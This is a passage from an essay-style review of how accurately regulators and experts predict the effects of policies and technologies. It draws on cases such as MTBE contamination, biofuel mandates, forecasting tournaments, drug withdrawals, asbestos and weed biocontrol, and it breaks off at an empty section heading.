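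Counting how often estimates were too high has a similar problem. Suppose a rule has a three-in-four chance of costing 60 and a one-in-four chance of costing 220. The average is again 100, so an estimate of 100 is unbiased, but it will be too high three times out of four. Simpson gives reasons to expect real costs to follow this lopsided pattern. For example, total cost is the cost per plant times the number of plants, and the product of two uncertain numbers tends to have many modest values and a few very large ones.

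He proposed a better test: plotting actual costs against estimates to see whether they fall around a line with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Across 18 rules, the fitted line had an intercept of −0.092 (standard error 0.132) and a slope of 0.948 (standard error 0.084). Chance could explain both differences from the unbiased values.

This result doesn't show that the estimates are unbiased. Eight of the 18 rules were Dutch, and only one came from the EPA. The published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), warns that finding no bias in such limited and noisy data is not strong evidence that there is none.

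Bias also matters less here than the size of individual errors. The ratio of estimate to outcome in Simpson's sample ranged from 0.207 to 11.2, so one rule cost nearly five times its estimate and another cost less than a tenth of its estimate. Errors in opposite directions may cancel out when a government adds up its total regulatory burden, but that is little help to someone deciding whether to approve a single rule.

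### Side effects in the margins

All these comparisons check an agency's estimate against the outcome, so they measure errors in the size of the effects it listed. They leave out effects the agency never listed, because those have no estimate to check. Harrington and colleagues say that whether agencies omit whole categories of cost is a separate debate, which they set aside because such costs are very hard to trace to a single rule.

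The researchers still mention some side effects in their comments. In 1975, Singapore began to charge drivers to enter the city centre in the morning. Officials had expected traffic there to fall by 25–30%, but it fell by between a third and a half. The researchers recorded this as a larger effect than predicted and added in a note that congestion got worse in other parts of the city.

Morgenstern describes a more harmful example from the US acid rain programme, which let power stations buy and sell permits to emit sulphur dioxide. A study of the year 2002 found that stations in the more densely populated east had bought permits from stations west of the Mississippi, so the pollution reached more people. The study estimated that health damage that year was several billion dollars higher than if each station had kept to its own permits. That comparison is with the same cap on pollution without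 trading, so the programme as a whole may still have done far more good than harm. The problem came from treating a ton of pollution as equally harmful wherever it was emitted.

Even researchers who look for side effects can miss them. Researchers studying energy standards for appliances used product tests and manuals to check whether efficient machines were worse in other ways, and found that most were not. But owners of front-loading washing machines made between 2001 and 2010 brought a class action over mould and won compensation. Laboratory tests are a poor way to detect mould that grows after months of use at home.

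### MTBE in groundwater

In 1990 Congress ordered refiners to sell cleaner-burning petrol, called reformulated gasoline, in the cities with the worst smog. The law required it to contain at least 2% oxygen by weight, because oxygen helps fuel burn more completely, but did not say which additive should supply the oxygen. Farm-state legislators had hoped for ethanol made from corn, but most refiners chose methyl tertiary-butyl ether, or MTBE, which was cheap and easy to send through pipelines.

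Petrol often leaks from underground tanks. Most of its ingredients cling to soil or break down before they travel far, but MTBE dissolves easily in water, hardly clings to soil and breaks down slowly. It also gives water an unpleasant taste and smell at a few tens of parts per billion. Santa Monica, California, found MTBE in its wells in 1995 and by 1996 had closed wells that supplied about half of its water.

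Scientists and EPA staff had warned about this. MTBE had been in some American petrol since 1979, as a replacement for lead, and by the mid-1980s it had reached wells in several states. In 1986, Garrett, Moreau and Lowry, three scientists working in Maine, reported that it spread farther and faster than the rest of the petrol. They recommended that companies either stop using it or store petrol containing it only in tanks with a second barrier against leaks. The next year, EPA staff noted in an internal memo that MTBE had contaminated drinking water in four states, and warned that leaking tanks could quickly make the problem worse.

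The EPA therefore ignored a warning about the contamination. Many of the legislators who voted for the oxygen requirement may never have heard the warning, so for them the contamination may have been an omission. The EPA had partly addressed the risk in 1988 by ordering the owners of old underground tanks to replace or upgrade them, but it gave them until December 1998. Reformulated gasoline went on sale in January 1995, almost four years before that deadline. Each timetable may have been reasonable by itself, but together they put much more MTBE into tanks that the government already knew were likely to leak.

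In their 1999 comparison, Harrington and colleagues judged that the EPA had estimated the cost per unit of reformulated gasoline accurately but overestimated the total cost. They mentioned MTBE only in a comment that public worry about its health effects had led some states to drop out of the programme. Those departures made the programme smaller and cheaper, so part of the reaction against MTBE was recorded as a lower-than-expected cost. The comparison did not include the cost of cleaning or replacing contaminated wells.

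A panel appointed by the EPA recommended in 1999 that refiners use much less MTBE, though it also found that reformulated gasoline had made the air cleaner. Congress removed the oxygen requirement in 2005.

### Biofuel mandates and land

In December 2007 Congress required fuel companies to blend increasing amounts of biofuel into American petrol and diesel, reaching 36 billion gallons a year by 2022. Up to 15 billion gallons of this could be corn ethanol. One purpose was to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, since growing corn takes in the carbon dioxide that burning the ethanol releases.

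But corn used for fuel can't also be used for food. If the price of grain rises, farmers in the United States and elsewhere have a reason to plough up grassland or clear forest to grow more, which releases carbon stored in the plants and soil. This effect is hard to measure because the new fields may be in another country, planted by farmers who don't know about the American law.

Scientists and economists had raised this problem before the vote. In August 2007, Righelato and Spracklen estimated in the journal *Science* that restoring forest on a given area of land would save more carbon over 30 years than growing biofuel there. A month later, Doornbosch and Steenblik warned in a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that demand for biofuel would put pressure on natural land. Congress also addressed the issue in the law, which required the EPA to include significant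 emissions from land-use change when it calculated a fuel's effect on the climate. Ethanol from new corn ethanol factories had to produce at least 20% less greenhouse gas than petrol, but the law exempted factories already built or under construction, and these could supply most of the corn ethanol it called for.

Two months after the vote, Searchinger and colleagues calculated in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land-Use Change* (2008) that corn ethanol would nearly double emissions over 30 years compared with petrol. The EPA, which had to turn the law into a detailed rule, estimated in its 2009 draft that emissions from corn ethanol made at a typical new plant would be 5% higher than petrol's over 30 years. After revising its assumptions, including those about crop yields, it concluded in 2010 that emissions from ethanol made at an efficient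 new plant would be 21% lower than petrol's, just enough to meet the 20% requirement.

Researchers still disagree about the effects of the US biofuel mandate. *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the mandate had added 2.1 million hectares of American cropland by 2016 and that corn ethanol was probably at least 24% worse for the climate than petrol. Scully and colleagues had estimated in 2021 that corn ethanol was 46% better. Both estimates depend on a model of what farmers would have planted without the mandate. If Lark and colleagues are right, the EPA foresaw the effect on land use but misjudged its size by enough to reverse the case for corn ethanol as a climate policy.

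The EPA also got the costs of the mandate wrong. Fuel companies can meet their obligations by buying credits, and credit prices in 2013 and 2014 exceeded the EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400%, according to a study that Morgenstern summarises. Speculation probably explains part of the rise. The EPA had also expected the mandate to save money because it assumed that petrol would cost almost twice as much as ethanol by 2022, but Fraas and colleagues report that the two prices stayed close. Factories that were supposed to make ethanol cheaply from grasses and farm waste never reached the expected scale, and the EPA had to reduce the required quantities.

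### Do analysts overlook side benefits?

Side effects can also be good. When the EPA analysed a plan to remove lead from petrol in the 1980s, its analysts found that less lead in the air would lower people's blood pressure. The estimated value of this benefit far exceeded that of the others, and the EPA made the rule stricter, as Harrington and Morgenstern report. Other benefits were discovered only after a rule had taken effect. Catalytic converters, which carmakers introduced in the 1970s to reduce air pollution, also remove most of the carbon monoxide from exhaust. Mott and colleagues estimated in 2002 that the resulting fall in accidental poisonings might have saved more than 11,000 lives in the United States. Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues likewise note in *Looking Back at 50 Years of the Clean Air Act* (2020) that researchers have identified new kinds of benefit from air quality rules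 after the rules took effect.

The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argue in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002) that analysts, judges and White House reviewers look much harder for a rule's side harms than for its side benefits. In 1991, for example, a federal court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not properly studied the dangers of the substitutes. Courts have seldom struck down a weak rule because the agency failed to look for the side benefits of a stronger one. Rascoff and Revesz see no reason to think side harms are more common or more serious than side benefits, so a review that looks only for side harms will make rules seem worse than they are. They want analysts to give both the same attention.

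Their critics can answer that the agency proposing a rule already has every reason to look for benefits, so it makes sense for outsiders to concentrate on harms. Agencies have since counted some large side benefits. When the EPA limited mercury from power stations in 2011, it could value the reduction in mercury itself at only $4 million to $6 million a year, but it estimated the total benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion, almost all because the same equipment would also remove fine soot. The EPA already knew how to measure the benefit of removing soot, though, and an agency that counts known benefits thoroughly may still miss one that nobody has thought of.

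## How well do experts predict effects when their forecasts are scored?

Audits of an agency's estimates depend on what the agency chose to write down and whether anyone later collected the data. Scored forecasts avoid much of this problem because the forecaster commits to a number or a probability in advance, and a researcher compares it with the outcome by a fixed rule. If the outcome comes from a randomised trial, the trial also settles how much of the change the plan caused, which people still dispute at Southern Indian Lake. The researcher scores every forecast, so nobody picks the cases after seeing which ones went wrong.

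This evidence is limited because the questions are small. Most of these forecasters spent a few minutes on a survey with little at stake, whereas a board studying a dam may spend years on it.

Researchers usually ask forecasters to predict which of several options will work best or how large an effect will be. A reviewer also has to identify effects that nobody has asked about. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so a single verdict on whether experts can predict effects isn't very useful.

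### Predicting the results of experiments

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics to forecast an experiment in which about 10,000 online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes to score points. The workers had different incentives, such as a payment per 100 points, a donation to charity or a comparison with other people's scores. Average scores ran from about 1,500 to 2,200. The forecasters saw a few of the results first, for a sense of scale, then predicted the other 15.

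DellaVigna and Pope asked professors, undergraduates and online workers to forecast the effects of different incentives. The professors were off by 169 points on average, the undergraduates by 187 and the online workers by 271, according to Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club*. Random guessing would have been off by about 416. The professors did much better than chance but only slightly better than the undergraduates, and their rank, field and number of citations made no difference. When DellaVigna and Pope scored only how well forecasters ranked the incentives, the experts did no better than the non-experts.

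The effects of real policies are harder to predict. A nudge is a small change in how officials present a choice, such as a reworded letter, meant to change what people do without forcing them. In *RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos collected 126 randomised trials from two of the largest American government teams that design nudges, and asked 237 people to predict a random selection of the results. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, which was less than most forecasters expected.

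Academic journals are a likely source of this optimism. Nudges in published papers had raised take-up by about 8.7 points on average, roughly six times as much, and DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for studies that found an effect. An expert who trusted the published papers would have been off by more than 7 points on average, compared with 1.4 for someone who guessed zero every time. Guessing zero is therefore a serious benchmark in this field, and AI models comfortably beat it in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026).

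Forecasters did worst in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021), which tested 54 four-week programmes to increase gym attendance on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. Public health academics, behavioural science practitioners and members of the public all predicted effects about ten times too large and failed to predict which programmes would work best.

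The tenfold error is hard to dismiss, but the failure to rank the programmes is weaker evidence than it looks. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, points out that each judge saw only three programmes, and that each programme got just five forecasts from practitioners and nine from academics. The results were also noisy. With about 1,000 people per programme, even the most successful one was statistically distinguishable from fewer than half of the others. If the noise is as large as the true differences between programmes, even perfect forecasts of the true effects would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the measured effects.

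In a later trial of 22 text messages that encouraged vaccination, forecasters had a better chance because they saw all of the messages. Members of the public did well, with a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual vaccination rates. The forecasts of the scientists who designed the messages did not correlate with the results. Neither group identified the best message.

Since 2020, economists have collected forecasts for many experiments on a shared website, the Social Science Prediction Platform. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed its first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts. In the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people. Specialists in the relevant field were no more accurate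 than other forecasters, and people who felt confident were less accurate than people who didn't. The finding on specialists counts against relying on a specialist's authority in a review. However, these were forecasts about single experiments, and a hydrologist may well have a larger advantage over a layman than a labour economist has over other economists.

Forecasters who rank effects correctly but misjudge their size can still achieve a high correlation with the results, because correlation ignores scale. Forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 1, 2 and 3. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* describes a project in which 119 researchers predicted how people would judge men and women who expressed anger. Their forecasts correlated at 0.87 with the results, but they expected a bias against women that did not reliably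 appear.

Sometimes experts also get the direction wrong. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, describe a study in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world. Economists predicted that 69% of people would return an empty wallet and 66% would return one holding $94, but 39% returned the empty wallet and 66% returned the one with $94. Evans and colleagues also reviewed 104 papers containing forecasts and checked how often forecasters could tell which of two policies would do better. Some ways of combining the forecasts did better than chance, which is a low standard for a method that might replace a trial.

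### Predicting events

The Manifund research proposal *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* distinguishes forecasts of what the world will be like from forecasts of what difference an action will make. Reviewers mostly need forecasts of an action's effects, but the most famous study of expert judgment tested forecasts of what the world will be like.

From the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question asked the expert to give a probability to each of three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. On average the experts barely beat someone who gave all three the same probability, and they lost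 to simple rules that extended recent trends. They did about as well outside their specialty as in it. However, they did beat chance on questions about the next year or so, and their accuracy declined towards chance as the forecasts reached about five years ahead. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything by one big theory.

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, tested social scientists on data they might be expected to understand. In the first tournament, 86 teams received past figures on topics such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, and forecast each month of the following year. Another round, with 120 teams, followed six months later. On average, the scientists were no more accurate than a historical mean, a straight line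 through past data or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams with expertise in the subject did better, as did teams that used simple models and past data. The first forecasts began early in the Covid-19 pandemic, an unusual period for such a test.

Newer results are similar. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) forecast developments in technology and global risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups did no better than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. They expected too much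 progress in green technology and too little in AI. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

Forecasting less accurately than a trend line is weaker evidence against reviewers than it sounds. Most things change slowly, so a forecast of "no change" is usually right, but it always misses a collapse. A reviewer who predicted that every fishery would stay as it was could have an excellent average score but would have missed the collapse at Southern Indian Lake.

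### Effects that nobody asked about

In all of these studies, the forecasters answered questions that other people had written. For *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), 54 academics and 512 online workers predicted a single quantity, efficiency, in up to 20 versions of a cooperation game. The researchers had chosen that quantity partly because experts would know it. The gym forecasters predicted gym visits, and nobody asked them to suggest other effects, such as members no longer cycling to work. In Tetlock's study, the options "more", "less" and "about the same" covered every possibility, so experts couldn't leave out the outcome that happened, even if they got the probabilities badly wrong.

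Asking experts to forecast an effect also alerts them to it. If somebody had asked Hecky and Ayles in 1974 how much the mercury in pike would rise, they would have had a reason to look into mercury. They might have misjudged the size of the rise, but they would not have left it out.

Suppose a reviewer thinks of a given harm with probability *q*, and, having thought of it, correctly judges it to be serious with probability *r*. Then

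chance of catching the harm = *q* × *r*

A reviewer who lists only a quarter of the harms that matter, and judges 80% of those correctly, will catch 20% of the harms that matter. From scored forecasts we can learn something about *r*, how often reviewers judge the listed harms correctly, but almost nothing about *q*, the share of important harms they list. A reviewer with good scores can therefore still have a high miss rate. Poor scores don't prove a high miss rate either, since a reviewer can estimate badly how far a shoreline will retreat and still know that it will.

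In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what is missing from a list. They showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, including a flat battery, ignition trouble and vandalism. People who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Others saw a version without three of the main branches. Judging by the first group's answers, they should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. People treated the list as nearly complete, even when they knew enough to add what was missing. A reviewer who starts from a developer's list of impacts is in a similar position, but has longer to think and can ask colleagues.

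### What improves the forecasts

Averaging helps the most for the least effort. These are the average errors in the key-pressing experiment, as Slate Star Codex gives them:

| Forecasters | One person | Average of five | Average of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 169 | 114 | 99 |
| Undergraduates | 187 | 115 | 95 |

Five undergraduates together easily beat one professor. The improvement then slows down, for a reason that matters to anyone setting up a review panel. Part of each person's error is their own, with a typical size *s*, and part is an error *b* that everyone shares. When *n* people average their forecasts, their own errors partly cancel, but the shared one remains:

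typical error = √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

With *b* = 95 and *s* = 139.5, the formula gives 169, 114 and 100 for the experts, almost exactly what they scored. The comparison is approximate because the formula strictly applies to squared errors. On these figures, a panel of a thousand professors would still have been off by about 95 points. Averaging would not have corrected the gym forecasts either, because all three groups erred in the same direction.

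To reduce omissions, a panel should combine its members' lists of effects, because averaging their forecasts doesn't reveal effects they left out. If each of *n* reviewers independently thinks of a harm with probability *q*, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 20%, ten reviewers would all miss it only 11% of the time. But reviewers who trained on the same textbooks are not independent, and if nobody in the field knows about the harm, *q* is zero for all of them.

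If forecasters are reliably too optimistic, their forecasts can be corrected afterwards. In a revised version of their paper, DellaVigna and Vivalt shrink forecasts towards more realistic values and give more weight to people with a good record. This kind of correction requires a record, which few reviewers of dams or drugs have, because nobody scores their predictions.

Training has a smaller effect. Tetlock and his colleagues ran a large forecasting team in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a roughly hour-long lesson in probability. Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained volunteers were 6–11% more accurate than the others in each of the four years. That is a good result for an hour of training, but far too small to correct a tenfold overestimate. The training may have worked better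 than the courses Dörner's team gave its volunteer mayors because its lessons applied directly to the questions that followed.

In the study of nudges, people who worked in nudge units did best. They were almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that their predictions were neither too high nor too low on average. Feedback probably explains this, since they had seen many trials come back with small effects, including trials that journals would not have published. Practical experience alone is not enough, since the practitioners in the gym study overestimated as badly as everyone else. Weather forecasters are also well calibrated, and they find out every day whether it rained, whereas an environmental consultant may never learn how a project affected the fish.

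When feedback takes decades, a forecaster can learn from how other people's forecasts turned out. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

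Flyvbjerg's remedy, based on an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar past projects, finds out how far each departed from its estimate, and adjusts the new estimate to match. Under guidance he helped write for the British government in 2004, planners who would accept a 50% risk of overrun should add 40% to the cost estimate for a railway, and those who would accept only a 20% risk should add 57%. That year, reviewers applied this method to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its planners had estimated £255 million and allowed about £64 million for surprises. Adding 57% to the £255 million gave £400 million.

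Flyvbjerg thinks the overruns are too one-sided to be honest mistakes, and suspects that promoters deliberately quote low costs to win approval. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau replied in 2013 that selection could produce the same pattern from honest errors, as it can in audits of environmental assessments. The correction to the budget is the same in either case, at least until promoters learn to expect it and start from a lower figure. A harder problem is choosing which past projects count as similar. A tram could belong with railways or with urban roadworks, and the two classes give different corrections.

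Reference-class forecasting is unusual in allowing for problems that nobody listed, such as buried pipes and lawsuits, because past overruns include their cost. A drug reviewer could use the FDA's record in the same way. About one in three drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 had a later safety event, so a reviewer who sees no problem with a similar new drug should still expect about the same risk. This figure can justify closer monitoring or a slower launch, but the reviewer can't tell from it which organ to monitor.

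## How do institutions deal with the effects that review misses?

Other safeguards usually remain after approval. Reviewers who expect a problem they can't name can still approve a plan and arrange for someone to watch what happens. Officials can limit the first release, attach conditions, monitor the results and withdraw permission, and people who are harmed can sue. All of this depends on someone noticing the harm in time to act.

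### After approval

In a staged release, only a few people or places get the new thing at first, and others follow if nothing goes wrong. The phases of a drug trial work this way, and a regulator could extend the idea by limiting early sales. Some arithmetic shows when that would help. Suppose *u* people start taking a drug each year and it harms a share *p* of them. Each case takes *L* years to appear and reach the regulator, who stops sales after *k* cases. By then *L* years' worth of users have taken the drug without any of their injuries showing up yet, so the number of people it will eventually harm is about

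*k* + *p* × *u* × *L*

If a drug gains a million new users a year and harms 1 in 10,000 of them two years after they start, then by the time the three cases needed to detect the harm have appeared, 203 people have been harmed or will be. Limiting sales to 30,000 new users a year reduces that to 9. But the third case then appears after three years instead of two, and 970,000 people a year go without a drug that may well be good for them. Staging the release makes little difference if the harm appears at once. It would not work for a harm that takes 40 years to appear, because nobody would ration a useful drug for that long.

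If the regulator hesitates after the third case, each year of delay at full sales harms another 100 people. Real regulators do hesitate. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, traced medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn in at least one country. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report of the reaction was four years. The first withdrawal typically came three years after that report, but for a quarter of the drugs it took eight years or more. Drugs whose reactions were reported sooner did not leave the market any faster after the report. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

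*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* covers 95 medicines withdrawn after being linked to deaths. The longest delay was 56 years, from the first reported death from phenobarbital in 1929 to its withdrawal in Sweden in 1985. Doctors elsewhere still prescribe phenobarbital for epilepsy, so that delay can't be attributed to neglect alone. A first report often concerns one patient, and a regulator who acted on every such report would remove many good drugs. In 71% of the withdrawals, however, case reports were still the best evidence anyone had. The delays for recent drugs look shorter than they are, because a drug launched in 2005 could appear in the data only if it was withdrawn less than ten years later.

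Follow-up of environmental projects is much less consistent. A 1992 Canadian law required officials to consider whether each project needed a follow-up programme to check the accuracy of the assessment and whether the mitigation worked. *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA* (Noble and Storey, 2004) reports that follow-up was rare and seldom done well. One of its cases is Hibernia, an oil platform off Newfoundland that had its own programme for monitoring social and economic effects. Auditors had 86 predictions to check, but there were no monitoring data for 67 and inadequate data for another 11, so they could check only eight. One of the eight forecast 2,265 jobs for the year employment peaked, and the actual number was 4,019.

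Collecting a lot of data doesn't solve the problem by itself. At the Rabbit Lake uranium mine in Saskatchewan, the company told a review panel that it had data from about 7,000 samples of air, water, plants and fish. But the method of testing fish had changed three times, two years of results had been discarded because of quality problems, and by 1986 nobody could find the vegetation plots from 1979. More than a decade of monitoring had given the panel few comparable figures on how mining had affected the fish.

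Noble and Storey propose checking whether a project met its environmental objectives instead of whether its forecasts came true. Auditors would learn less about forecasting, but they would more easily catch effects that the forecasts left out. A monitor who had to confirm that the fish were safe to eat would have found the mercury at Southern Indian Lake, even though nobody had predicted it.

Lutter found few proper analyses of past rules, so rules may get the least follow-up of all. Since 1980 the law has required American agencies to review, within ten years, rules that heavily burden small businesses. But an agency can do this by considering complaints and changes in technology, without measuring the rule's effects. Even an obvious problem can take a long time to fix. After Santa Monica found MTBE in its wells, Congress took ten years to drop the oxygen requirement that had put so much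 of the chemical into petrol.

### Collingridge's dilemma

By the time the evidence is good enough to act on, acting may have become much harder. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," in a passage that appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). Once the need is obvious, he added, change is expensive, difficult and slow. His example was the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered its design or use cheaply, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, whole cities and industries depended on cars.

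People can sometimes control a technology, although Collingridge's dilemma, taken literally, implies that they never can. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats the dilemma as a real tension that some conditions ease. Regulators have done well when the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. A new kind of engine, for example, still emits known pollutants. They have also done well with nuclear power and airliners, whose risks are hard to calculate, because a small number of competent organisations run these systems and build in several layers of protection. Research is even easier to control because funders can stop it. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, though the article leaves open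 whether that was due to good judgment or luck.

Regulators have done worse when the technology was hard to define, as with nanotechnology or artificial intelligence, and when the harm depended on how people chose to use it. The other bad cases involved a newly discovered mechanism of harm, such as the destruction of the ozone layer by gases that everyone had thought harmless. According to the article, a new mechanism is likely to predict trouble better than a new technology does. Southern Indian Lake fits this well, because dams were an old technology but the release of mercury from flooded soil was a new discovery.

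The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 histories of hazards that governments were slow to control, including asbestos. Asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Gee and Greenberg recount in their chapter, *Asbestos*, that nobody checked the story and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

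A British government study in 1930 found lung scarring in 66% of workers who had spent 20 years or more in the asbestos industry, even though it left out everyone who had already quit through ill health. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules the next year, then brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years. In 1998 it decided to ban white asbestos, the most widely used kind. At the time, researchers expected past exposure to cause another 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over 35 years.

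Even a vigilant inspector would have struggled to tell whether the 1931 asbestos rules were working. Lung cancer appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker's first exposure, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. A 1955 study of a factory in Rochdale found that long-serving workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. But few of them had worked only in the cleaner conditions under the rules for long enough to show whether those conditions were safe, and by the time they had, conditions would have changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". It is one reason the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* include long-term monitoring of health and the environment.

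Asbestos illustrates only half of Collingridge's dilemma, though. A competent observer saw the need for change within 20 years, when the industry was still small. After that, the main failure was not acting on warnings, and an official with the power and curiosity to check the patient's story would have done more to prevent it than better forecasting.

Liability might have given the asbestos companies a reason to check for harm themselves, because a firm that must pay for harm nobody foresaw gains by looking for it early. But the largest claims came decades after the decisions that caused the harm, so nobody who ran an asbestos company in 1930 had much to fear from them. The British manufacturer Turner Brothers was paying £1 a week to the widows of workers with asbestosis under arrangements that it had barely changed since the 1930s. The American company Johns Manville filed for bankruptcy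 in 1982, while still profitable, to handle the claims against it. In 2000 the family of a surgeon won £1.15 million for his death from dust he had breathed in hospital tunnels as a student and trainee around 1970.

### Organisms that nobody can recall

Monitoring is much less useful when a plan releases something that can breed. In 1935 scientists working for the Australian sugar industry brought roughly 100 cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland and released their offspring to eat the beetles that were damaging the cane. The entomologist Walter Froggatt warned that the toads could become a great pest. The federal government banned further releases but lifted the ban the following year. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them and have since spread across northern Australia.

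Releases against weeds have a far better record. Researchers look in the weed's native range for an insect, mite or fungus that attacks it, then test whether the candidate (called an agent) will attack anything else. They offer it a series of plants, starting with the weed's closest relatives and moving to more distant ones, and see whether it feeds, lays eggs and completes its life cycle on each. Expert groups then advise the national plant health agency. The American and Canadian agencies coordinate their decisions on releases proposed for both countries, according to iBiocontrol's *Classical weed biocontrol*.

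Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, looked for damage to other plants from 512 agents released around the world to control weeds. They counted damage as significant if it affected a whole plant population, and four agents (0.8%) had caused significant damage. Another 39 had fed on other plants with no known lasting effect on those plants' numbers.

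Two of the four were never deliberately released where they did the most harm. One was the cactus moth, which was introduced to Caribbean islands in 1957 to control native cacti. It later reached Florida, either by flying or on nursery plants, and now threatens one of the rarest cacti in North America. The release was legal, and no one was required to consider Florida's cacti first.

The best-known deliberate release was of a weevil, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, which American officials introduced in 1969 to control thistles on grazing land. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, explain that surveys in Europe had already found it on several kinds of thistle. Reviewers asked whether the weevil would spare crops and correctly judged that it would. But testers had no duty to protect native thistles and tried the weevil on only one of them. It now attacks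 many, including Pitcher's thistle, which is protected as a threatened species.

Hinz and colleagues also judged that 70 of 132 cases of attack on other plants were predictable from the evidence available before release, although in 21 of these the damage was more extensive than expected. Of the other 62 cases, 58 involved plants that researchers had never tested. Only four involved a plant they had tested and wrongly cleared, and none of those four did significant harm. Weed reviewers were therefore very good at judging the harms they checked for, and nearly all their surprises came from harms they had not checked for.

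They also got better at choosing which plants to test. Before 1960 they tested agents on crops, if at all, and 14.8% of releases led to attacks on other plants. From about 1990 they increasingly included native relatives of the weed, and the figure fell to 5.3%. The real fall may be smaller, because newer agents have had less time to do damage and people have had less time to notice it. Hinz and colleagues also can't say how much of the fall came from better tests and how much from stricter regulators.

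Several things made this kind of review easier than most. The question was narrow, and researchers could answer it by putting the insect on the plant. They had a reliable guide to which plants to test, since three-quarters of the attacks were on plants in the weed's own family. Agents that became abundant were no more likely to attack other plants than agents that stayed scarce, so the results of a small test generally held after the insect had multiplied. Researchers also had a worldwide catalogue of releases, so each generation of testers could find out what the last one had missed.

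But review alone doesn't explain the agents' safety record. Even among those first released before 1960, 82% have no record of attacking other plants. Most insects that specialise in one weed are probably safe, so even a careless review would have approved few dangerous ones. Suckling and Sforza also acknowledge that most programmes never studied what their agents did after release, though they think somebody would have noticed if a plant population had collapsed.

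Indirect effects are harder to rule out. Flies released to control knapweed may have increased the number of deer mice, which eat the fly larvae. When beetles cleared St John's wort from parts of the western United States, other weeds often replaced it. Testing the insects on potted plants could not have revealed either effect.

### What caution costs

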